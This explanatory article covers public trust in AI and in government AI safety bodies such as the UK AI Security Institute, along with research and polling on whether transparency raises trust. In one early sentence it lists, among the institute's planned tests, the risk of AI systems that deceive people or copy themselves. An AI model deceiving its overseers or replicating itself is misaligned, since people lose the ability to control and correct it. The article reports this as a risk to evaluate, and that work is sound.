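# Public trust in AI and its governance, and whether an open safety body strengthens it

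## What do trust, transparency and a safety body mean?

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and study their risks. A common argument is that the public will trust such a body more if it publishes its research and works in the open, and will then also put more trust in AI and the institutions that govern it. Direct evidence on this is scarce, because the bodies are young and few researchers have asked the public about them. Most of what researchers know about openness and trust comes from studies of older regulators of food, medicine, schools and finance. In that research, "trust" and "transparency" each cover several things, and a result about one kind of trust or transparency often doesn't hold for another.

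### Safety bodies

A safety body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whether or not it can make rules. The British one opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for it, lists three functions. The institute evaluates AI systems by running structured tests of what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. It researches safety, including better ways to test. It also passes information between companies, governments, academics and the public, through channels that companies join voluntarily. The first evaluations were to cover whether AI could help people commit cyberattacks or make weapons, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system that deceives them or copies itself.

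The limits on the institute's remit matter as much for trust as its functions do. The UK government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". It is not responsible for decisions to release a system, and its evaluations do not aim to designate any system "safe", partly because tests can miss some of a system's capabilities. When a medicines regulator licenses a drug, patients can take the licence as a judgement that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The institute gives AI users no such judgement, so anyone who believes it has cleared a chatbot for use is trusting it for a service it does not provide. The government also expected the institute's work to "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI, and a sceptical citizen could hold that aim against a body whose job is to look for dangers.

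The UK government gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) its current name in February 2025. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading AI systems before and after their public release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

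### Trust and its grounds

Most research on regulators uses a definition of trust from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party expects the second to do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can watch or control it. Similarly, public trust is people's willingness to depend on a body or technology they cannot check themselves, because they expect it to act well.

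*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who needs to move into a nursing home. They cannot assess the quality of its care, so they assume, or hope, that the inspectorate has done its job. If it has not, they may end up in an unsafe home. Members of the public are in much the same position with advanced AI, since hardly any of them could find out whether a new model would help a stranger make a weapon.

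Vulnerability also separates trust from behaviour that looks like it. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when a third party will punish cheating, since they then run little risk. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and employees respond by keeping bad news to themselves. Similarly, a clerk who uses an AI system because the employer requires it may not trust the system, so the number of people who use AI is weak evidence of how many trust it.

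People have three main grounds for trusting a regulator: competence (its skill and effectiveness), benevolence (its concern for the public's welfare) and integrity (its honesty and record of keeping promises). A safety body could do well on one ground and badly on another. Its staff might run excellent tests and report the results truthfully, while citizens doubt its benevolence because they suspect that it cares more about the growth of the AI industry than about them.

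### Trustworthiness and distrust

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a quality of the body or technology in question. A trustworthy regulator is competent, benevolent and honest, whatever people think of it. People can trust a body that doesn't deserve it, or distrust one that does. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of the investors who entrusted their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and who had, if anything, too much trust. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she proposes aiming for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, rather than more trust overall. Researchers who study AI call trust that follows trustworthiness "calibrated trust". An ordinary opinion poll cannot detect it, because a poll records only what people believe about a body.

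It is less clear how distrust relates to trust. Many surveys treat distrust as the bottom of the trust scale, so anyone with a low score counts as distrustful. Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*. They surveyed 752 people in nine countries who deal with regulators professionally, including politicians, civil servants, compliance managers and members of interest groups. They asked respondents, on scales from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the national regulator and, as a measure of distrust, whether their organisation should be watchful in case the regulator's actions harmed it.

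After allowing for differences such as age, country and type of organisation, the researchers found a correlation of −0.187 between respondents' answers on trust and distrust. Correlations run from −1, where one measure always falls as the other rises, through 0, where they are unrelated, to 1. The correlation would be close to −1 if distrust were simply the reverse of trust, but many respondents gave high scores on both questions. Respondents' ratings of the regulator's trustworthiness correlated closely with trust (0.571) and hardly at all with distrust (−0.114).

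The watchfulness question may exaggerate the gap. A bank's compliance manager has good reason to keep an eye on an authority that can fine the bank, however fair the authority is. Verhoest and colleagues also allow that people may trust an agency in one task and distrust it in another, so the two attitudes could still be opposites within each task. Their respondents were insiders, and the public may think differently. Even so, a low trust score may not mean active suspicion, and whatever raises trust may not calm suspicion. Latusek, Pikos and Wardaszko (2024), in *Development and validation of a scale for citizen distrust in public organizations*, offer a separate questionnaire for ordinary citizens' distrust, but most of the polls on AI and its regulators measure only trust.

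### How surveys measure trust in regulators

Large international surveys usually rely on a single question answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Academic studies more often present a list of statements, for instance that an agency is expert or that it acts in the interest of citizens, and average the answers. Grimmelikhuijsen's Dutch research team used nine such statements, adapted from a scale covering competence, benevolence and integrity. The answers were so closely correlated that the team combined them into one score. Respondents seem to have rated every statement based on a general good or bad impression of each regulator. This makes it hard to tell from such a study whether a regulator's openness affected its perceived competence, benevolence or integrity.

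Before their experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues asked 1,546 Dutch adults how well they knew three regulators and whether they trusted each to do its job well.

| Dutch regulator | Had heard of it | Had a reasonably good idea of what it does | Trusted it to do its task well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority for the Financial Markets | 65.7% | 27.8% | 62.8% |
| Health Care Inspectorate | 94.1% | 54.0% | 68.8% |
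| Inspectorate of Education | 95.6% | 58.9% | 69.6% |

More than twice as many people trusted the financial authority as could say roughly what it did. What Mayer and colleagues call the propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that affects how much someone trusts a stranger before learning anything about them, may partly explain this. People's views of government in general probably also contribute. Many people asked whether they trust a young technical body such as AISI are likely to answer on the same basis, and because they know so little about it, their answers could change quickly once it is in the news.

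*Measuring citizen trust in regulatory agencies* (2024), a review of recent studies and seven major international surveys, concluded that high-quality measures of trust in regulatory agencies are lacking. Two surveys with different wordings can therefore produce quite different percentages even when public opinion is the same.

### Trust in whom, or in what?

Someone who tells a pollster that they "trust AI" might mean that a chatbot's answers are usually right, that its maker handles their data properly, or that the authorities would step in if something went wrong. Mayer and colleagues complained in 1995 that researchers who fail to specify who is trusting whom tend to slide from one object to another without noticing. With AI there are at least four objects to keep apart:

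- AI systems, which people may expect to be accurate and safe to use;
- the companies that build them, which decide what to release and what to disclose;
- the safety body, whose tests and reports may or may not be sound;
- government as a whole, including the ministers and legislators who decide what to do about the body's findings.

The classic definition of trust, from Mayer and colleagues, fits AI systems awkwardly. It applies to another party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own, and it is debatable whether a chatbot qualifies. Surveys about AI generally ignore this difficulty and also use "trust" to mean reliance on a technology.

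A small change in a questionnaire's wording can change the object of trust. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* includes statements from an earlier scale about a municipality, with "the federal government" replacing the municipality. The statements stay almost the same, but a citizen may well think highly of the town council and little of the national government. Similarly, a poll about "government regulation of AI" does not directly measure trust in AISI, which does not regulate. The hope that a respected safety body will make people trust AI more depends on trust transfer, the passing of trust from one object to another, which needs separate evidence.

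### Kinds of transparency

In research on government, transparency means releasing information that lets outsiders monitor an organisation. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2017) reviewed 187 studies. They covered the openness of administrations, elected politicians and budgets, and different stages of government work, from decision-making to results. Five narrower terms are enough to describe the evidence on regulators.

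Decision transparency means telling the public what a body decided, and how or why. Suppose a financial regulator catches a lender breaking the rules and gives it a year to improve instead of a fine. Publishing the reasons, for example that a fine could bankrupt the lender and hurt its customers, is rationale transparency. Publishing the minutes of the meeting at which officials argued the case is process transparency. The British food regulator goes further on process transparency by streaming live video of committee meetings.

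Targeted transparency means that a regulator publishes information about the firms it oversees. For instance, the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate publishes reports on the quality and safety of the care it inspects. Readers of these reports learn much more about the hospitals than about the inspectorate itself.

Latent transparency is the public's knowledge that it could obtain information, whether or not anyone does. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) uses the US Freedom of Information Act as its example. Most Americans will never file a request, but they may be somewhat reassured to know that they could.

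A safety body fits these categories only in part. When it publishes test results for a company's model, this is close to targeted transparency. Decision transparency would mean explaining which models it chose to test, what it advised ministers, and why it held a finding back. It does not license or fine anyone, so it has fewer decisions to explain than a regulator, and experiments on how the public reacts when a regulator explains its sanctions apply to it only by analogy.

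### Survey experiments and effect sizes

If people who follow a regulator's publications trust it more than others do, the publications may have raised their trust, or they may follow the publications because they already trusted the regulator. A survey experiment avoids this ambiguity. Researchers divide respondents into groups at random, show each group a different text, and then ask everyone the same questions. The groups should be alike on average in everything except the text, so a clear difference in their answers can be attributed to the text.

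Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues assigned roughly 500 respondents to each of the three Dutch regulators. A control group read only a short description of the regulator's purpose. Everyone else read that the regulator had given a rule-breaking organisation a second chance and then imposed a sanction a year later. One of these groups learned only of the decision to sanction, a second also read how the regulator had reached it, a third also read the reasons for it, and a fourth read both. All respondents then rated their trust in the regulator. Senior inspectors had corrected the texts to make them realistic, but the setting was still artificial because few citizens ever read a regulator's account of a decision. The researchers also measured trust only minutes after the reading and did not follow up to see whether any change lasted.

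An effect size expresses how much difference the text made. Researchers often report statistical significance as well, which concerns only whether chance could easily have produced the result; with a large enough sample, even a trivial difference will pass that test. The Dutch team used a measure called partial eta squared:

partial eta squared = variation due to the texts ÷ (variation due to the texts + unexplained variation)

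Across the three regulators, the texts accounted for about 2% of this variation in trust (an effect size of 0.020). The effect size was about five times as large, at 0.102, for the change in respondents' agreement with the regulator when it moved from the second chance to the sanction. The square root of 0.020 is about 0.14, which can be read roughly like a correlation. By statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.10 is weak, 0.30 moderate and 0.50 strong. The texts' effect on trust is therefore real but small, and it describes people who were shown the text.

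## Why might open work by a safety body win trust, and why might it not?

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, made the case for safety bodies in July 2024 by arguing that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." She was responding to a question in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview, about what she would say to people who think that safety means slowing AI down. She said almost the same in August in *U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Elizabeth Kelly...*, an episode of the Washington AI Network's podcast. In May her superior, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, had linked safety directly to innovation in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*: "Safety fosters innovation."

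Kelly began with safety and did not mention openness. Her host compared AI to an electric car, saying that few people would buy one with a 10% chance of bursting into flames and that more would buy it if the maker made it safer. Safety affects car sales because buyers hear about fires. Hardly anyone can tell whether a new AI model is safer than the last one, so a safer model wins no extra trust unless somebody tells the public it is safer and the public believes them.

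The UK government's founding paper for its own institute comes closer to an argument for openness. It argues that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems because companies' safety research follows no common standard, and because most tests of the most advanced systems take place inside the companies, where outsiders, including governments, cannot verify the results. The government therefore wanted an institute free of commercial pressure to run its own tests and share the findings, including with the public, when that was safe.

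*Trust in AI* (2024), a review of the research, reports that some researchers think people distrust AI because the system of rules around it is underdeveloped. On this view, companies cannot win public trust just by making their systems explainable or standardising performance measures. An authority has to press them to take their duties seriously and check how they interpret those duties. A safety body without legal powers can do some of this checking but can put little pressure on companies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), another review, recommends working through institutions that people already trust, such as universities and independent regulators.

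Kelly and the UK government both count wider use of AI among the benefits, as does Computing's *Breaking the doom loop*, a trade-press article that calls for transparent governance as a route to "sustainable AI adoption". The goal of wider use conflicts with protecting the public when a test goes badly. If an institute finds that a model would help someone build a weapon, protecting the public may require that fewer people use it, at least until the company fixes it. An institute that also has to promote adoption has a reason to play down the finding. Kelly answered that companies want safe products too, because an accident is one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. That is plausible for harms that customers notice, but less so for harms to other people, such as the victim of a cyberattack who has never used the model that helped the attacker.

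### From a published report to trust in AI

Openness can produce the trust that Kelly described only if the body publishes its work and members of the public, or people they rely on, notice and understand it. The work must then lead them to think better of the body, and in turn of AI and the institutions that govern it.

The first step works only if the body can publish enough to be worth reading. The UK government argued that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. That sensitivity also limits what the institute can publish. Outsiders cannot verify secret government tests any more than they could verify a company's private ones, so they have to take the institute's word instead of the company's.

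Few citizens will read a technical report on an AI model, so public trust depends mostly on journalists, academics, campaigners and politicians picking up the report, describing it accurately and being trusted themselves. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and only 18% trusted journalists. A safety body whose findings reach the public through newspapers may therefore lose credibility. Latent transparency might reduce the reliance on such intermediaries, if people feel reassured just by knowing that they could look. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested this idea, but the results went against the researchers' expectations.

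A safety body's work is also hard to explain to the public. A long report full of test scores means little to most readers, while a one-word verdict such as "safe" would mislead them. Even readers who follow the report will think better of the body only if what they learn is better than what they already believed. Openness can reveal poor work, though its supporters tend to assume that what readers learn will raise their opinion of the body.

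The last step assumes that trust in an overseer spreads to what it oversees. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, calls this the stewardship pathway, in which people welcome AI because they expect legitimate institutions to govern it responsibly. The study contrasts this with a substitution pathway, in which people welcome AI because they distrust human officials and see machines as a cleaner alternative. A more trustworthy public body might make AI less attractive to people in this second group. The survey could not show how common either way of thinking is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* suggests that influence could also run in the other direction, with better governance of AI raising trust in institutions more broadly.

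An invented example shows how quickly the numbers fall. Suppose that half the public notices a report, half of those people understand it, half of those think better of the body, and half of those then think better of AI:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

Only about 6% of the public would end up trusting AI more. The calculation is simplified, because a friend's opinion or a reassuring headline can replace several of the steps. Still, it shows why a survey experiment, in which everyone notices the text, may overstate how much publication increases trust in practice.

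### Why openness might raise trust

The oldest explanation is that openness lets citizens monitor a public body. Political scientists often compare citizens to an employer (the principal) and the body to an employee (the agent) who knows much more about the job. An agent whom nobody watches can do careless work unnoticed. If the agent has to publish its work, carelessness could be exposed, so it has a reason to do the work properly, and the principal gets some evidence that it has.

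People who could check all of a safety body's work would not need to trust it. As O'Neill (2002) says in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." But monitoring can build trust when people check part of the work and rely on the body for the rest. For example, independent researchers might repeat one of the body's published tests on a model that anyone can use. If they get the same result, they have some reason to believe the results of tests that the body has to keep secret.

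In the Dutch experiment on three regulators, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues started from the psychological theory that people think about distant things in general terms and about near things in detail. People are socially distant from a powerful organisation whose staff seem unlike them, even if its office is nearby. If they know nothing about what it does, they fall back on stereotypes about government, such as waste and inefficiency. An account of a real decision gives them something specific to judge, and the researchers expected this to raise trust.

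The prediction holds only if the stereotype is worse than the reality. Most Dutch adults already trusted the three regulators before the experiment, so details could spoil their good general impression. A safety body that starts with a vague but favourable reputation could lose trust in the same way.

Fair procedure could also build trust, because people may accept a decision they dislike if they can see that the body treated everyone alike. Besides opening its meetings and minutes, a regulator can publish in advance the steps it will follow. This looks especially useful for a safety body. If it announced how it chooses which models to test, anyone who suspected it of sparing a favoured company could check its choices against the rule. Experiments outside AI have had mixed results. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues cite one in local government where seeing the procedure raised trust and one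 about a school's rules that found the opposite.

Finally, publishing may reassure people regardless of the content, because a body that volunteers information seems to have nothing to hide. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies and found that most examine what citizens think of the information, and few examine the act of disclosing it. Ripamonti then designed an experiment on disclosure itself, with the motive people see behind it as one of the factors. Motive could be a problem for safety bodies, because a reader who thinks an institute publishes to help sell AI has grounds to discount even an accurate report.

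### Why openness might lower trust or leave it unchanged

Openness can disappoint people, because it often shows them officials compromising, changing their minds and working with poor information. Grimmelikhuijsen (2009), in *Transparency of local public decision-making*, asked whether citizens who read a local council's minutes would become disenchanted by its "muddling through". A safety body would run this risk even if its staff were excellent, because the science of testing AI is immature. The UK government promised that its institute would clearly communicate the limits of its tests. Experts may respect the institute for admitting those limits, but someone who had assumed it could tell whether a chatbot is dangerous may conclude that it isn't up to the job.

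Openness can also produce more material than people can read. O'Neill describes a public "flooded with information" about government departments, schools and hospitals, down to the minutes of minor public bodies. She argues that this material adds to confusion unless somebody sorts and assesses it, and there is little reason to expect more trust unless people already trust whoever does the sorting. On her account, openness works only where some trust already exists, which is a serious problem for the argument that openness creates trust.

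Motivated scepticism is the tendency to look for faults in a conclusion one dislikes and to accept a welcome one without much scrutiny. If a safety body reports that a new model's safeguards withstood the body's attacks, someone who thinks AI companies are reckless will look for weaknesses in the test. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated will accept this report, but will pick apart the next one if it contains a warning. Reading the same reports brings them no closer to agreement. *Transparency and trust*, a Dutch study of online disclosure, raises the similar worry that openness may just give critical citizens more material for blaming government over small mistakes.

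Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues expected that rationale transparency could help here, since a clear justification gives sceptics a reason to accept a decision they oppose. It could also backfire, because each reason is another claim for a determined sceptic to attack. If a report raises trust among people who already liked the body and lowers it equally among those who did not, average trust can stay the same while the public becomes more divided. Ripamonti found that the studies largely neglect such differences between social groups.

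Publication can also make a safety body's work less honest. O'Neill warns that people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth", and she gives the example of head teachers who write bland, uninformative references. Officials at a safety body could likewise soften a warning that they expect a company or a minister to read in the newspaper.

### O'Neill's objection

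All these mechanisms concern how much people trust, and O'Neill's more basic objection is that this is the wrong aim. She gave her fourth 2002 Reith Lecture, "Trust and Transparency" (BBC, *The Reith Lectures 2002*, 2002), when British institutions were publishing more than ever and polls reported that trust in them was falling.

Her argument starts from the difference between secrecy and deception. Patients tell doctors things in confidence, and close relatives do not show each other their bank statements, yet these relationships can be full of trust. Deception destroys trust because the deceiver deliberately misleads someone who was relying on them. Openness removes secrecy, but it does not stop anyone from publishing falsehoods, and the technology that spreads information spreads misinformation just as well. So a policy that aims only at openness may do nothing about deception, the real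 cause of distrust.

O'Neill also argues that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source, question that source and check at least some of what it says. Publishing more documents does not help readers who can do none of this. She instead proposes "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain what they have done, including their failures, to independent judges with the time and experience to assess the evidence. A safety body might do this by giving outside specialists access to its tests and letting them report on the quality of its work. The public could then use the specialists' judgement, but would still have to decide whether to trust them.

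O'Neill's observation that trust seemed to recede as openness advanced is the weakest part of the argument, because it does not show that one caused the other. People may have lost trust for other reasons, or might have lost more of it without the openness. She also doubts the polls. People say they distrust the water companies but drink tap water even though bottled water is available, so she sees little good evidence that people trust less than they used to. If she is right, the polls cannot show that openness failed. Her point about checking does not depend on the trend, and it matters more for safety bodies because they publish material that few people can check.

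In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill turns the objection into two practical questions about any system of accountability. Does it make institutions more trustworthy, and does it help people decide whom to trust? A system can do one without the other. Doctors who give patients long consent forms are probably trustworthy, but most patients can't understand the forms, so the forms don't help them judge. School league tables have the opposite problem. Parents can read them easily, but the tables rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that a top grade means the same in every subject. A safety body faces the same choice between a technical report that few can read and a simple rating that leaves out what matters.

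### Calibrated trust and the uses of distrust

Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti, two scholars of public administration, make a similar objection about AI. They say many studies look for "levers" to make citizens trust AI more without asking whether the systems deserve it. In *Worthy of Trust?*, Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) call the likely result "manufactured trust", trust that exceeds the quality of the systems. They blame a preoccupation with whether people will accept and use the technology. Kelly explained the value of trust in the same terms. According to Flanders and Nungsari's summary, a 2026 article by Busuioc and Maggetti with the same title proposes aiming for calibrated trust, grounded in people's vulnerability, in accountability and in demonstrated trustworthiness.

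Experimental economics gives a practical reason to calibrate trust in AI rather than simply raise it. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments since 2020, finds that some people fail to use AI that would help them, because it is opaque or because they distrust the institutions behind it. Others rely too much on flawed systems or share too much of their data. A campaign that raised everyone's trust would help the first group but harm the second.

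Distrust is sometimes the right response. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that good design alone should not win over a person affected by an AI system if they have good reason to believe someone is using it against their interests. Suppose a landlord uses an accurate AI system to find the highest rent each tenant will tolerate. The tenant gains nothing by trusting it, and a safety body's assurance that the model passed its tests would not answer the tenant's complaint about how the landlord uses it.

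Democratic theory includes an older case for distrust. *Between too much and too little*, a DemocracySpot essay on trust in government, points out that the designers of modern constitutions built them on suspicion. Montesquieu wanted to separate powers so that no ruler could control citizens arbitrarily. David Hume advised that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave". If citizens trust a bad government anyway, its leaders have little reason to improve. By the same reasoning, a safety body that everyone trusted could become careless without anyone noticing.

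The essay compares trust in government with a measure of government effectiveness in 135 countries. In 89 of them the two roughly match. In 29, people trust the government less than its effectiveness would justify, and in the remaining 17 they trust it more. Higher trust would be a clear improvement only in the 29. The trust figures come from a World Economic Forum survey of executives, and many countries change category when the essay instead uses the World Values Survey, which polls the general public. The counts are therefore rough, but they still illustrate why more trust is not always better.

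Distrust can also do harm. O'Neill gives the example of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it was more dangerous than the diseases. If a safety body warned correctly that criminals were using a particular AI system to defraud people, citizens who distrusted the body might ignore the warning and lose their savings. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti accept that unconditional distrust can undermine public governance and defend only a measure of "healthy skepticism". Trust and vigilance can go together, since many of the professionals Verhoest and colleagues surveyed trusted their regulator and also thought it wise to watch it.

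### Telling good bodies from bad ones

Supporters of openness can accept most of this and still reply that, without publication, outsiders could not tell a good safety body from a bad one. DemocracySpot takes this view, arguing that openness is useful because it helps people raise or lower their trust, whether or not average trust rises. O'Neill's own proposal also needs some kind of openness, since independent judges cannot assess evidence they never see. In a review of the research, Porumbescu, Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022) similarly conclude that greater transparency does not necessarily bring more trust or better government, but they still regard it as a hallmark of democracy.

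Some indirect evidence suggests that informed citizens adjust in this way. DemocracySpot cites the political scientists Armen Hakhverdian and Quinton Mayne, who found that better-educated people trust institutions less in corrupt countries and more in clean ones. Education may help people notice and care how officials behave. The finding is a correlation across countries and concerns government in general, so it only modestly supports the idea that the public would learn to judge a technical body from its reports.

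Whether open work wins trust also depends on who checks it. A badly run safety body can publish too, and a polished report may look better than a careful one full of caveats. Publication helps the public tell a good body from a bad one only if someone competent examines the work, is free to criticise it and can get the public to listen. Some AI companies advertise their ethics mainly to avoid regulation, which critics call ethics-washing. According to *Trust in AI*, customers who see through this may trust the companies less, so the effect depends on customers recognising it.

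We can therefore judge a safety body's openness by whether it raises trust or by whether it makes trust better placed. These two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the public rates its trust in two safety bodies, one well run and one badly run, from 0 to 10. The figures below are invented.

| | Trust in the well-run body | Trust in the badly run body | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
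| Both work in secret | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both publish work that outsiders can check | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Both publish only flattering summaries | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Average trust measures how much the public trusts safety bodies overall, while the difference in trust between the bodies measures how well the public tells them apart. Flattering summaries produce the highest average but don't help the public tell the bodies apart. Work that outsiders can check lowers the average, but it moves trust away from the body that doesn't deserve it. A poll that reported only average trust would therefore make the summaries look more successful than the checkable work.

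## How far do people trust AI, its makers and those who govern it?

Most Americans doubt the information that AI produces, the people who run AI companies and the politicians who might restrain them. In India, Indonesia, Germany and several other countries, large majorities trust their own country to regulate AI. Nearly all of this evidence comes from opinion polls.

### AI systems

Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults between 19 and 23 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, on how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 3% answered almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Quinnipiac combines the last two groups to count 76% of Americans as having low trust. But anyone who has had both right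 and wrong answers from a chatbot could sensibly choose "only some of the time", so part of the 76% may trust AI about as much as its accuracy warrants. The 27% who said "hardly ever" are a better measure of outright distrust.

The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% a year later, but their reported trust in AI barely changed.

Quinnipiac also asked people how much they knew about AI. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 44% were excited about AI and 50% were very concerned, compared with 12% and 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. These figures don't show that learning about AI causes either feeling, since people rated their own knowledge and some may have read up on AI because it already excited or frightened them. But they do suggest that a better-informed public could be both more enthusiastic and more anxious, rather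 than simply reassured.

### AI companies

In a second release under the same title, on 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll reported how much Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. It found that 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all, so 24% had at least some trust and 74% had little or none. The question did not specify what people were trusting these leaders to do, so someone who trusts them to build working products but not to warn the public of dangers would have had to give one answer for both.

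The polling company Gallup and Bentley University ask a narrower question, which is whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of respondents said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so. "Businesses" includes every bank or shop that uses AI, so the result is weaker evidence about trust in the few firms that build the most advanced systems.

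Americans also want companies to be more open. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 12% thought they were doing enough. This doesn't mean that people would trust companies more if they were more open. Some may want the information because they expect to find something wrong.

*AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), a tracking study of AI brands by the commercial pollster Morning Consult, found that distrust of the industry was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. In the United States, AI was among the least trusted industries the pollster followed. In Africa, South America and Asia, average net trust (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) was about +50 points. In Japan, trust and use rose together, unlike in the American polls. The report measures trust in brands, and a customer can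 trust ChatGPT as a product without having a view on whether its maker tests it properly.

### American politicians

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Thirty-one percent approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI.

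From 9 to 13 October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked half of a sample of 2,545 adults which party they trusted to do a better job on AI. Of those asked, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans, 6% both equally and 49% neither. Sampling error alone can't explain the ten-point difference from the AP-NORC result for "neither". Differences in wording probably explain more of it than a change in opinion within two weeks.

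The October poll is more informative because respondents answered the same question about 12 other issues. AI had the highest share of "neither" answers, ahead of reducing corruption in government (41%) and well ahead of healthcare (30%). General dislike of the parties cannot explain that gap, since it would affect every issue. One possible reason is that neither party had a well-known position on AI for voters to trust.

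In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 57% believed that the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% believed the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that a third of Republicans shared this criticism of the administration and that 62% of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

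In another Reuters/Ipsos poll in November, 26% of registered voters approved of Trump's handling of AI and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. AP-NORC found 31% approval in September, but it surveyed all adults, not just registered voters, so the two figures do not establish a decline.

### Government compared with industry

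Two American surveys from 2026 differ on whether people distrust the government or the industry more. The non-partisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. In October, researchers at the University of Southern California polled 2,980 people about data centres, the large computing sites that AI depends on. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that 71% did not trust big technology companies "at all" to act in society's best interest on this issue, while 59% had no trust at all in the national government.

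The eight months between the surveys may explain some of the disagreement, but the questions also differ. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), people rated their confidence in the government to regulate AI "effectively" and in companies to develop and use it "responsibly". "Effectively" suggests competence, whereas USC's phrase about society's best interest suggests benevolence, so a person could consistently think that the government is ineffective and that technology companies are selfish.

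The surveys also define distrust differently. Pew counted people with "not too much" confidence as well as those with none, while the USC figures cover only those with no trust at all. Data centres raise local complaints that have little to do with whether an AI model is safe. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason.

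Pew found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, whereas Republicans had previously been more sceptical. In its 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The most likely explanation is that people answer partly according to which party holds the White House. If so, trust in a government safety body could rise and fall with elections, even if its staff and methods stayed the same.

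### Trust outside the United States

In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries the same questions about regulating AI. It surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Respondents could say they had "a lot of", "some", "not too much" or "no" trust. The table counts the first two answers as trust and the last two as distrust, and gives the median across the 25 countries. The figures come from Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*.

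| Who would regulate AI | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively varied widely. In India 89% trusted their country, including 71% who had a lot of trust, while in Greece only 22% did. About two-thirds or more trusted theirs in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Israel, Indonesia and South Africa. Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

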